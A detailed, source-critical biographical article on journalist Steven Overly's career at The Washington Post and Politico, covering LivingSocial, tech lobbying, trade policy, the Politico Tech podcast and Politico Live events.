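# Steven Overly: a career in technology and trade journalism

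## Business and technology reporting at The Washington Post, 2010 to 2017

Steven Overly is a Washington journalist who has covered business, technology and trade since 2010. He spent seven years at The Washington Post and moved in 2017 to Politico, where he reported on technology lobbying and later on trade. He began hosting the podcast Politico Tech in 2023 (Roush, *Overly to host “Politico Tech” podcast*, 2023). He then took an editorial post at Politico Live, the division that stages interviews, panels and conferences. Politico is a Washington-based news organisation that covers politics and policy. John Harris and Jim VandeHei started it in 2007 (Brueck, *Half of Politico’s Bigwigs Are Leaving This Year*, 2016), and the German publisher Axel Springer has owned it since 2021.

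Most accounts of Overly's career come from people with a reason to present it well. When a reporter changes jobs, editors write a farewell or welcome memo to their staff, and Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, publishes many of these. David Cho, the Post's economy and business editor, and Zachary Goldfarb, its assistant business editor, wrote the memo that covers the Post years. Overly also has his own website, and conference organisers print speaker biographies. These sources all agree, but they share wording, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Roush's 2023 notice repeats Cho and Goldfarb's line on LivingSocial almost word for word. The biography that Meridian, a Washington organisation for diplomacy, printed for its summit shares phrases with Overly's site, and Project Liberty, a group that campaigns to reform the internet, used a shorter version of much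 the same text in November 2024. Overly's published articles, a fellowship announcement made at the time, and other outlets that picked up his work provide firmer evidence.

Overly earned a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Maryland in 2010. *Columbia names 2015-16 Knight-Bagehot fellows* (Roush, 2015) reports that he edited the university's daily student newspaper and spent summers as an intern at Baltimore's Daily Record, Cleveland's Plain Dealer and a Florida paper, the St. Petersburg Times. By 2015 he was teaching at Maryland as an adjunct while working at the Post. On his site, he describes the courses as beginner and advanced news reporting and writing.

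His other degree is a master's in journalism from Columbia University, where he held a fellowship in 2015 and 2016. He also spent ten days in Berlin on a programme of the German-American Fulbright Commission, studying German politics and transatlantic relations. The programme covered the rise of nationalism in Europe and how Germany's history shapes public attitudes to privacy, the media and foreign affairs. Overly describes the trip on his website but doesn't give the year.

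### Capital Business and the LivingSocial story

Overly joined the Post in 2010, the year he graduated, as a reporter for Capital Business, the paper's publication on the Washington region's economy. He covered technology, biotechnology and venture capital. Cho and Goldfarb highlighted his reporting on the rise and decline of LivingSocial and on the District of Columbia government's attempts to build up a local start-up scene. The two subjects overlapped because LivingSocial was the start-up the District most wanted to keep.

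LivingSocial sold daily deals, which are discounted vouchers for restaurants, shops and outings. Four Revolution Health employees founded it in 2007 and at first wrote small Facebook applications, including Visual Bookshelf and Pick Your Five. In 2009, LivingSocial bought a small company called Buy a Friend a Drink and began offering coupons for free beers and cocktails, Mangalindan wrote in *What's next for LivingSocial* (2012). LivingSocial grew very quickly, and at its height it had 4,500 employees and a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to Bisnow's *Groupon To Lay Off Remaining LivingSocial Staffers, Close Company's DC Office*.

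LivingSocial took in $238 million in 2011 and lost $499 million. In October 2012, Fortune (2012) reported, it posted a loss of $566 million on revenue of $124 million. Most of that loss was a $496 million write-down, because companies it had bought were worth far less than it had paid. Without the write-down, it still lost about $70 million, more than half its revenue. In November 2012 it laid off about 400 people, or about 9% of its workforce, mostly in sales and customer service.

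In 2012 the District government offered LivingSocial tax breaks and other incentives to open offices and hire in the city. A year later the company was cutting staff and subletting space, and had not reached the size at which the tax breaks would begin. Overly's colleague Jonathan O'Connell wrote the Post's October 2013 article on the shortfall. Overly was one of several Post reporters who covered LivingSocial, though the farewell memo does not mention the others.

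Two of Overly's articles, two years apart, look at what became of LivingSocial. *How LivingSocial is giving rise to the next wave of Washington start-ups* ran in Capital Business in February 2015, when the company was shrinking towards 800 employees. It reported that many people who had quit or lost their jobs there had founded technology companies in the same city. When Groupon, LivingSocial's larger rival from Chicago, agreed to buy what remained, Technical.ly's *Groupon acquires a beleaguered LivingSocial* (2016) suggested that these founders might be the company's greatest legacy in Washington technology. It named Alan Clifford of Galley and Susan Tynan of Framebridge as examples, and referred readers to the Post for the wider pattern.

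The thesis is appealing but hard to test. LivingSocial hired thousands of people, many of them already drawn to start-ups, so some would probably have founded companies anyway. Crediting LivingSocial with the new companies would require knowing how many. The article does establish a more modest point, that people with start-up experience stayed in Washington after the jobs had gone.

*RIP LivingSocial: The fast rise and slow demise of a daily deals company* appeared on 25 February 2017, by which time Overly had moved to the Post's Innovations blog. It follows the business from its first deal in July 2009, through its spread to 25 cities within a year, to its sale to Groupon. Overly reported that the sale price was zero. Groupon had declined to disclose the price in October 2016, saying only that it was "not material". According to Technical.ly, LivingSocial had raised more than $928 million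 from investors.

The account of LivingSocial's end was slightly early. News came in March 2017 that Groupon would dismiss the last 95 LivingSocial employees, 30 of them in April, and close the remaining Washington office.

Overly also wrote outside the beat. In a farewell memo, Cho and Goldfarb praised his "knack for reporting pieces beyond his beat" and mentioned three cover stories, without dates or headlines: one on the economy of Ocean City, a Maryland beach resort, after the recession; one on local developers who were putting up taller buildings; and one on the trouble immigrant entrepreneurs had in getting visas. Only the visa story is close to technology, since founders from abroad need permission to stay in the country before they can run a company there. The memo was written as a farewell, so its praise should be read with that in mind.

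### Federal policy and the year at Columbia

By the spring of 2015 Overly had moved from local business to national policy. On 1 May 2015 Roush described him as a national reporter on federal technology and energy policy. Cho and Goldfarb described a "brief stint" covering technology at PowerPost, the Post's online section on federal politics and policy, and did not mention energy. The dates support "brief", since the article on LivingSocial's former staff had run in Capital Business in February and Overly's leave of absence began later that year. The change of subject mattered more to his later career than the length of the job, because at PowerPost he covered what government did about technology, and the job he took at Politico in 2017 was similar.

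The leave was for the Knight-Bagehot Fellowship, a year of study in economics and business at Columbia for working journalists. The fellowship is named after the Knight Foundation, which endowed it, and Walter Bagehot, the 19th-century editor of The Economist. The class of 2015–16 also included reporters from Bloomberg News, the BBC, the Los Angeles Times and Fortune. Overly writes that he was one of ten journalists selected, while Roush listed nine. Columbia Journalism School takes up to ten a year, so a late addition or a withdrawal could explain the difference, or Overly may have rounded the number from memory.

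The fellowship is a course of graded university classes, and most of them are not about journalism. Under the present rules, in Columbia Journalism School's *Knight-Bagehot Curriculum*, fellows complete at least 30 credit hours over two semesters, and they choose between two routes:

| | MBA Experience | General Business |
|---|---|---|
| Credits at Columbia Business School | 21 | 15 |
| Credits for the weekly Knight-Bagehot seminar | 3 | 3 |
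| Other credits, anywhere in the university | 6, related to the fellow's subject | 12, related to business |

Fellows on the MBA route join the business school's entering class and take its core courses in corporate finance, accounting and economics. Those on the general route take half their classes elsewhere, such as in the law school or the school of international affairs. All fellows attend a weekly seminar, mainly on journalism and the business of journalism, and a weekly dinner with executives and editors. Fellows may not do outside work while classes are in session, even for their own employers.

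These are the current rules, and the 2015 rules may have differed in detail. Overly says he studied corporate finance, accounting, strategy and global economics alongside MBA students during his year, which broadly fits these rules. That sounds like the MBA route, though general students take some of the same classes. The training would clearly be useful to a reporter who had spent years covering LivingSocial, a story partly about a write-down and a balance sheet.

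The fellowship by itself leads to a Certificate in Economics and Business Journalism rather than a master's degree, and fellows who want an MBA have to apply for a second year. Overly also lists a Master of Science in journalism, and his biographies from Meridian and Project Liberty mention a master's from Columbia. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so all three accounts probably come from Overly, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

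In March 2016, during Overly's year away at Columbia, LivingSocial laid off more than half of its remaining staff. Overly had covered the company before he left, but Andrea Peterson reported the layoffs for the Post.

### The Innovations blog

Overly returned to the newsroom in July 2016 and took over Innovations, the Post's blog on new technology. Cho and Goldfarb listed his subjects as cars, artificial intelligence and robotics, with a focus on self-driving cars and their possible effects on the economy and culture. Overly says on his site that he "led coverage" of emerging technologies, which may not mean that he managed other reporters. The editors' memo describes him as running a blog. He later covered artificial intelligence on Politico Tech as well.

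*Humans once opposed coffee and refrigeration. Here's why we often hate new stuff* is one of Overly's earliest pieces from this period and the easiest to trace through other people's writing. Cho and Goldfarb credited him with having explained "the reasons humans hate new technology", but the explanation came from Calestous Juma, a Harvard professor whose history of such resistance, *Innovation and Its Enemies*, had just been published. Juma's cases include mechanical refrigeration, recorded music, genetically modified crops and a genetically engineered salmon. Overly presented Juma's thesis to newspaper readers.

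In an interview with The Conversation, Juma said that people oppose a technology because they expect it to take something from them, not merely because it is new or because they are ignorant. The expectation can be enough, whether or not the loss is real. Much of the opposition will therefore come from people who like the existing product or make their living from it.

In the Post, Juma argued that coffee took centuries to catch on in Europe because Europeans already had tea, beer and wine and saw no need for another drink. Consumerist's *3 Reasons We Don’t Fully Embrace New Things Right Away* (2016), which summarised the Post article on 22 July, presented this as a case of people being happy with what they have. Juma concluded from this example that a technology "overwhelmingly superior to its predecessors" will probably win in the end, whatever the resistance.

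The rule is weaker than the history behind it. Unless someone defines "overwhelmingly superior" beforehand, the phrase will seem to fit every technology that succeeds and none that fails. Coffee is also odd support for the rule, since Europeans adopted it without giving up tea, beer or wine. The claim about loss is stronger, because one can ask who stands to lose from a new machine before anyone knows whether it will succeed. For driverless cars, which Overly was covering on the same blog, the answer would start with people who drive for a living.

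The headline's phrase "we often hate new stuff" also comes close to asserting something Juma denied, that people hate things for being new. Editors often write headlines, so Overly may not have written this one.

Overly wrote at least two obituaries for the Innovations blog, one for LivingSocial and one for the video cassette recorder.

Overly's last day at the Post was 3 May 2017. Cho and Goldfarb gave the day and month but no year. The year follows from their remark that he had returned "last July", after a fellowship that began in 2015, and from the LivingSocial obituary of February 2017. A later Politico staff memo, also published by Talking Biz News, gives May 2017 as the month he joined. That date is also consistent with a note Overly sent to his contacts when he changed beats at the start of 2021, reproduced by Talking Biz News, in which he said he had covered technology policy and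 lobbying at Politico for more than three and a half years.

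## Reporting on technology lobbying and trade at Politico, 2017 to 2023

Politico hired Overly to cover "the tech industry's efforts to lobby and influence Washington leaders", according to a farewell memo from his editors at the Post that Talking Biz News published. He kept that beat until the start of 2021, then covered international trade and economics for about two years.

Accounts of these years by Overly, his editors and conference organisers list the subjects he covered but name no articles. They are decent evidence of what Politico assigned him to cover, but little help in judging what he found out or how well he reported it.

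### Technology companies in Washington

Reporters who cover lobbying start with public filings. Companies that employ lobbyists must report to Congress every quarter how much they spent, which bills and issues they lobbied on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met or describe what was discussed, so reporters have to learn that from people who were there.

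Technology companies' spending on lobbying was growing when Overly took the job. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $21.7 million on federal lobbying in 2018, more than any other company, and Facebook spent nearly $13 million. Both were company records, Euronews (2019) reported, using figures from the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in American politics. The totals leave out what the companies gave to think tanks and other organisations that shape policy debates, so a reporter who read only the filings would miss some of the companies' influence.

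The 2016 presidential election had made Washington much more interested in these companies, partly because of Russian attempts to influence voters online. In the autumn of 2017, a few months after Overly joined Politico, Google gathered about 200 of its policy staff in Monterey, California, for a two-day retreat. They debated whether the company's size had made it too attractive a target for regulators, as Bergen, Frier and Wang (2017) reported in *Google, Facebook, Twitter scramble to hold Washington at bay*. Google also faced antitrust claims in Europe and an American bill that would have made online publishers more liable for other people's posts.

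Overly reported on Washington's investigations into data privacy, disinformation, online speech, market competition and online safety, and on Silicon Valley's response to them. Annie Allen, the executive producer of Politico Live, later described an "onslaught of Washington probes" in a staff memo summarising his work, which Roush (2025) published in *Politico taps Overly as editorial director of Politico Live*.

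In 2017, the Post editors described the job as covering an industry that was trying to influence the government. Allen described the government investigating the industry and the industry reacting. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company under investigation has more reason to lobby, but Allen was writing eight years later, when the number of investigations was well known. Overly's own description is closer to the editors'. He writes on his site that he covered the efforts of Silicon Valley's most powerful companies to shape "public policy and political rhetoric".

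Several of Allen's subjects could come up in one hearing. On 29 July 2020, the chief executives of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple testified to a House antitrust panel. Republicans raised online speech, accusing the companies of bias against conservatives. Democrats mostly asked about possible abuses of market power, and their questions drew some surprising admissions, according to Axios' *Tech's major powers face heat during House antitrust hearing* (2020). Overly was on the beat at the time, though none of the accounts of his career mentions the hearing.

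It also shows why hostility from both parties doesn't necessarily produce a law. One member may want to regulate a platform for removing too many conservative posts and another for crushing its competitors, but they want different bills, and a lobbyist can exploit that disagreement. For a reporter, finding out which complaint a politician means to act on is more useful than counting how many politicians are angry.

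*Steven Overly*, an undated one-line biography on the law and national security site Lawfare, describes him as a "tech policy reporter". This supports the general account of his beat but adds no detail.

### The move to trade

At the start of 2021, Overly wrote to his contacts that he was moving to "the world of global trade and economics". He planned to cover Joe Biden's strategy for dealing with China's economic and technological rise, Biden's attempts to repair trade relations with Europe, and how countries were carrying out their trade agreements. Talking Biz News reproduced the note. Overly wrote it as he changed beats, so later biographies are a better guide to what he went on to cover.

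Overly writes on his site that he documented "the Biden administration's rejection of decades-old trade norms". For decades, presidents of both parties had mostly tried to lower tariffs and sign agreements that opened foreign markets. Donald Trump broke with that policy before Biden took office. He put tariffs on the European Union and other allies, halted talks on a trade deal with the EU, and took the United States out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Biden put more weight on alliances but did not rush back into free trade agreements, according to Foreign Policy's *Biden Opens Sneaky New Front in Trade War Against China*. "Rejection" is a fair word for Biden's policy only if it includes declining to undo what Trump had done. Overly gives more of the background in his note to his contacts, where he describes the previous four years as a time of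 "trade deals shredded and redrafted at a rapid clip".

The administration wanted to compete with China without starting a wider trade war. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, said in October 2021 that "our objective is not to inflame trade tensions with China". White House officials told reporters that they would welcome changes in China's behaviour but had to plan for a China that might not change. NPR (2021) reported that Tai wanted to spend more at home because China and other countries had been investing in their infrastructure for decades. This made domestic spending part of trade policy, so trade reporters had to follow it as well as negotiations and tariffs.

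Relations with Europe were more mixed than the reset Overly had expected in his note. There was some early progress when the United States and the EU suspended tariffs on each other's goods in March 2021. But the biography that Meridian printed refers to the administration's "trade fights with China and the European Union", without specifying the fights with Europe. One dispute during Overly's time on the beat was over the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which limited a tax credit for electric cars to those assembled in North America. European governments objected that this discriminated against their carmakers.

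Overly also writes that he travelled with and interviewed cabinet secretaries and senior lawmakers, and reported from around the country on steel, semiconductors and food prices. Travelling with a cabinet secretary gives a reporter more time with them than a press conference does, although the secretary's staff usually choose the stops.

### Where the two beats met

Overly told his contacts that he "won't be leaving tech entirely behind", and the subjects he planned to keep covering show how much the beats overlapped. One was digital services taxes, which several European countries had introduced or planned on the revenue that large companies earn from online services such as advertising. The American government argued that the taxes singled out American companies and threatened tariffs in return. A reporter following the dispute needed to know how tariffs work and how Google and Facebook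 make money. Overly had reason to learn the latter on the lobbying beat.

He also planned to cover data privacy agreements. In July 2020 the EU's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that thousands of companies used to transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States. The court objected to American intelligence agencies' access to the data. Privacy had been on Allen's list of subjects from the technology beat, but here the remedy depended on negotiations between the United States and the EU.

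The other subjects concerned China. Overly named Huawei, the telecommunications company, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as part of the "decoupling", or gradual separation, of the American and Chinese technology industries. He also mentioned entity listings, which are additions to the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and organisations that American firms may not supply with certain goods without a licence. The department had added Huawei in 2019.

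Semiconductors, which Overly lists among his subjects on the trade beat, became the clearest case of trade policy aimed at a technology. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced rules to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The stated purpose was to protect national security and foreign policy interests (*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, 2023). Unlike a tariff, which makes a product more expensive, these controls were meant to keep products out of China altogether. A reporter covering them would have to ask about technology as well as trade, including which chips the rules covered and whether Chinese companies could make their own.

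The overlap in subject matter is well supported, since Overly described it in advance and his later list of topics is consistent with it. Judging whether his years on the lobbying beat made him a better trade reporter would require reading the articles.

### Leaving the trade beat

Talking Biz News reported that Overly was leaving the trade beat "to work on a new project" at Politico. The notice has no date and doesn't name the project, which was very likely the podcast Politico Tech. It must have appeared before 1 August 2023, when Roush reported that Overly, previously a global trade reporter, was now hosting the podcast.

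In an April 2025 memo, Allen wrote that Overly had helped create and launch the podcast two years earlier, which suggests a launch in the spring of 2023. He may have left the beat some months before that, since a new podcast takes time to prepare.

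## Hosting Politico Tech and directing live events from 2023

Politico (2023) released a two-minute trailer for Politico Tech on 1 August 2023 and the first full episode the next day. This is a little later than Allen's "two years ago" implies, so Allen was either rounding up or counting the months of preparation. The first guest was Ronnie Chatterji, who had worked on microchip policy for the Biden administration and was leaving the White House that week.

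Politico advertised the show as a "daily download" on how technology disrupts politics and policy. At first it was daily, with episodes of 13 to 20 minutes on each of the first 12 weekdays. Many of the subjects came from Overly's old beats. In the second week he covered the Commerce Department office handing out subsidies for chip factories, and in the third he interviewed Ken Buck, a Republican congressman whose bills against the market power of companies like Google and Amazon had mostly failed.

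He also interviewed Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's new office in San Francisco. De Graaf was surprised to find chief executives more comfortable with regulation than their lobbyists had suggested, though executives have good reason to sound agreeable to a regulator's envoy.

### Making the show

Politico Tech came out most weekdays and had a small team. Overly writes on his website that he worked with one senior producer and was responsible for "nearly every stage" of an episode. He chose the angle, booked the guests, wrote the script and promoted the episode on social media. He also kept writing articles. The 2025 credits list Nirmal Mulaikal as producer, who also co-hosted and produced another podcast, Politico Energy.

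Politico published 30 episodes of the daily show over the 32 weekdays from 24 January to 10 March 2025. In about a third of them, a Politico reporter discussed a story they had been working on. Adam Wren, for example, had looked into whether government data could end up in Elon Musk's businesses. In most of the others, Overly interviewed someone from outside Politico, such as an official, a campaigner or an author with a new book.

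Most episodes had a single guest, so any opposing argument had to come from Overly's questions or from a guest on another day. For example, someone who heard only one of three episodes from around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 would have got a lopsided picture. Before the summit, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged leaders not to give up on the safety debate. Afterwards Alondra Nelson, who had helped write Biden's AI Bill of Rights, gave a sceptical account of Vice President JD Vance's speech there. Both guests favoured caution, but earlier that month Overly had interviewed the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley investment firm that wanted fewer state rules on AI.

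Overly also recorded in front of audiences. In the memo Roush published, Allen lists interviews at the British embassy in Washington, a US–Canada summit in Toronto, the CES technology fair in Las Vegas and the 2024 Democratic convention in Chicago.

### Why directories list more than 1,000 episodes

Allen credited Overly with hosting and producing "all 381 episodes" by 14 April 2025. The number is plausible, because there were about 440 weekdays between the launch and the memo, and some were probably skipped for holidays. "All" is slightly too strong, because Mohar Chatterjee conducted the interview on 11 August 2023 and Mulaikal was guest host on 31 January 2025.

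Podcast directories list many more episodes. Play Podcasts, which copies its list from Politico, listed 1,037 in May 2026. The difference comes from the feed, the file that podcast apps read to find new episodes. A publisher can start a new show on an old feed to keep the old show's subscribers, but the old episodes then appear under the new name.

Politico appears to have reused the feed of an earlier news podcast, Politico Dispatch, for Politico Tech. Pod Engine's *POLITICO Tech*, a page on a podcast statistics site, dates the feed's first episode to 3 March 2020, more than three years before Overly's first. *Could Michigan spell the end for Bernie?* (2020) came out a week later. Directories now list it under Politico Tech, but its credits name Jeremy Siegel as a host of Politico Dispatch. An August 2020 episode on Black Lives Matter has the same credit. On the audio site TuneIn, the web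 address for Politico Tech still contains the older show's name.

| Period | What the feed carried | Usual schedule |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to July 2022 | General political news, as Politico Dispatch | Weekdays |
| December 2022 | A short series on darknet marketplaces, the first to use the name Politico Tech | Most weekdays for two weeks |
| August 2023 to March 2025 | Politico Tech, hosted by Overly | Weekdays |
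| Spring 2025 | Politico Tech | Mondays and Thursdays |
| June to December 2025 | Politico Tech | Thursdays |
| October 2026 | The Decoded podcast | Several a week |

The episode count also fits, since subtracting Overly's episodes and the darknet series from 1,037 leaves a little over 600, and there were about 600 weekdays between March 2020 and July 2022. The Dispatch credits are all from 2020, so the show's use of that name until 2022 is inferred, but the format hardly changed.

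The ratings are mixed up in the same way. One reviewer on Politico's Apple page praises an episode about the Boston mayoral race, which has nothing to do with technology. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how listeners rated Overly's show.

The show came out every weekday until at least 10 March 2025, then on Mondays and Thursdays, and was weekly by 12 June. The twice-weekly schedule therefore lasted three months at most. Politico gave no reason for the reduction, but Overly took on a second job in April, which may be why. Episodes also became longer. Most of the weekly ones ran for 20 to 25 minutes, and an October interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, ran for 41.

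### Three episodes from 2025

Politico's free show notes list the subjects of each conversation but seldom include the guest's answers, so they are better evidence of what Overly chose to ask about than of how well he asked about it. Pod Engine offers transcripts of 370 of the feed's episodes to paying customers.

On 17 July 2025 Overly interviewed Father Paolo Benanti, a professor who is the Vatican's unofficial adviser on AI. Pope Leo XIV had repeatedly warned that AI endangers humanity, while the United States and other governments were moving away from regulating it. Overly and Benanti discussed ethical concerns about AI and the duties of regulators. According to the notes, Benanti thinks regulators have a duty to make hard decisions, which the notes don't list.

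The 14 August episode was an "exit interview" with Dean Ball, who had just left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ball had helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, published three weeks earlier. Overly had already discussed the plan with two guests who had not worked on it, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman.

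Overly and Ball discussed how far government should regulate AI, Trump's decision to let China buy American microchips, and whether the rush of investment would end in a market bubble. The chip question followed directly from the 2022 export controls, introduced while Overly was covering trade. Ball had just resigned as an adviser, which usually lets a person speak more freely, but Overly was asking him about his own work, and he planned to keep influencing policy from outside government.

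Ten months later Dean Ball joined OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures, a new team working on the company's AI policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of the AI industry and the government. There is no sign that he had the job in mind when he spoke to Overly.

In the 11 December episode, Overly talked to his colleagues Gabby Miller and Brendan Bordelon about Trump's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Overly had followed this dispute all year. The Andreessen Horowitz interview in February was about it, and in June he asked Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December Trump announced that he would sign an executive order instead. The show notes predicted that the order would please technology executives, anger some Republicans and lead to a legal fight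 with the states.

Trump signed the order the same day. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) described it as intended to limit state regulation. Politico's notes had described it more strongly, as "aimed at banning state AI laws". The difference matters because overriding state law is ordinarily a power of Congress, and a president acting alone has a weaker legal basis for it. Hendrix's guest, the law professor Olivier Sylvain, had already argued that the order would fail in court.

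Politico later added a correction, saying it had updated the episode because of "a mischaracterization of Andreessen Horowitz's policy position". The correction, which also appears in a June 2026 listing of Politico's episodes, doesn't include the original wording or the name of the person who made the mistake. In February, Politico had written that the firm wanted federal law to override state law on AI development. That position is narrower than opposing every state law on AI, and the mistake may have been to confuse the two, but this is a guess. Politico deserves credit for publishing a correction, though a more specific one would have been more useful to people who had heard the first version.

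None of these sources gives Overly's opinion on whether AI is dangerous or how governments should regulate it. On his website he lists the rise of AI among "the most consequential issues facing society today", a view few technology reporters would dispute. The July episode on the AI Action Plan was titled "Trump's AI plan is a gift to Silicon Valley — with a catch". Overly may have written that title, since he handled so much of the production, but the episode notes are unsigned, and the title is a judgement only about who gains from the policy.

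### Politico Live

Allen announced on 14 April 2025 that Overly was joining Politico Live in North America as editorial director, effective immediately. Overly became responsible for the editorial content of every event, working with editors and reporters across Politico's newsrooms. He reported to Allen and worked closely with Jessie Niewold, the division's executive director. Allen wanted the events to reach people who did not attend, through video, audio, newsletters and articles. Overly would keep hosting the podcast "for the time being", which suggests that Politico did not expect him to do both jobs indefinitely.

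The job has a commercial side. Allen wrote of lifting the "live journalism business to new heights", and the events have corporate sponsors, often with an interest in the policies under discussion. An editorial director therefore has to keep the journalism separate from what the sponsors are paying for.

The programme for Politico's *AI & Tech Summit* (2025), held in Washington on 16 September, shows how the division handled this. Politico journalists moderated seven sessions, with guests including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, and the senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Three other sessions, for Salesforce, Adobe and the wireless industry group CTIA, were headed "Executive Insights" or "Executive Remarks", which look like labels for sponsored slots. Politico's chief commercial officer, Cally Baute, moderated two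 of these, and Adobe's chief legal officer gave remarks without a listed moderator. Keeping reporters out of such sessions is a sensible rule, although some of the audience might not notice the change.

Overly gave the closing remarks but moderated none of the sessions. The programme lists him under both his titles. Two days later, on Politico Tech, he and two technology reporters, Bordelon and Anthony Adragna, discussed what the summit's speakers had said about competition with China and about online speech after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Allen had asked for this kind of reuse. Overly was also reviewing an event put on by his own division, though it was newsworthy, with several senior officials on the stage.

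He also worked for other organisers. At CES in January 2024 he was listed for a session on spam and a round table of policy journalists, and that November he was listed as a speaker at Project Liberty's summit on the future of the internet. Overly says he moderates panels and interviews for news organisations, associations and corporations, but doesn't say which of them pay him.

In April 2025 he was also teaching master's students at Johns Hopkins University. Allen described the courses as journalism and media relations, but Overly mentions only media relations.

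### Decoded and Overly's current post

The last new episode of Politico Tech in its old form came out on 18 December 2025. In it, Overly interviewed Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, about a plan to recruit 1,000 technology specialists into government. Directories checked in May and June 2026 listed no later episodes, and the show notes contain no farewell.

Brooker (2026) reported in February, in *Why audio and video is ‘big part’ of Politico growth strategy*, that Politico had ten podcasts and planned more, preferably where it already had a strong newsletter. Her article doesn't mention Politico Tech. Politico had cut about 3% of its staff in January, but it did not offer voluntary buyouts to the audio team, so the cuts don't obviously explain why the show stopped.

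The feed resumed with Decoded, Politico's technology policy initiative, launched on 16 September 2026. Nearly 50 journalists in several countries contribute to it, and it includes a daily newsletter and a series of conferences. *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026) names Christopher Cadelago as executive editor for global technology and California. The newsletter's four authors include Bordelon and Calder McHugh, who had both appeared on Overly's podcast. The announcement mentions neither Overly nor a podcast host.

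By 19 October the feed had 1,053 episodes and a new description introducing "The Decoded Podcast". A recent episode was about a warning to the White House from Microsoft's president. Pod Engine still lists Overly as the host, but his name could easily be left over from 2025. The same page still calls the show Politico Tech and describes it as weekly, although its three latest episodes came out on consecutive weekdays.

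Public sources do not make clear who hosts the Decoded podcast or what post Overly holds now. The latest dated evidence of him as a host is the December 2025 episode, and the latest evidence of his title at Politico Live is the September 2025 summit programme. He may well still be editorial director. Politico Live runs the Decoded conferences, which would fall within that job, but Politico's (2026) event page for the San Francisco conference on 1 December lists the programme as "to be announced" and names no organiser or moderator. Roush (2026), in *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter*, reported that Andrew Atterbury writes the newsletter, Decoded's latest addition, and Nate Robson edits it.
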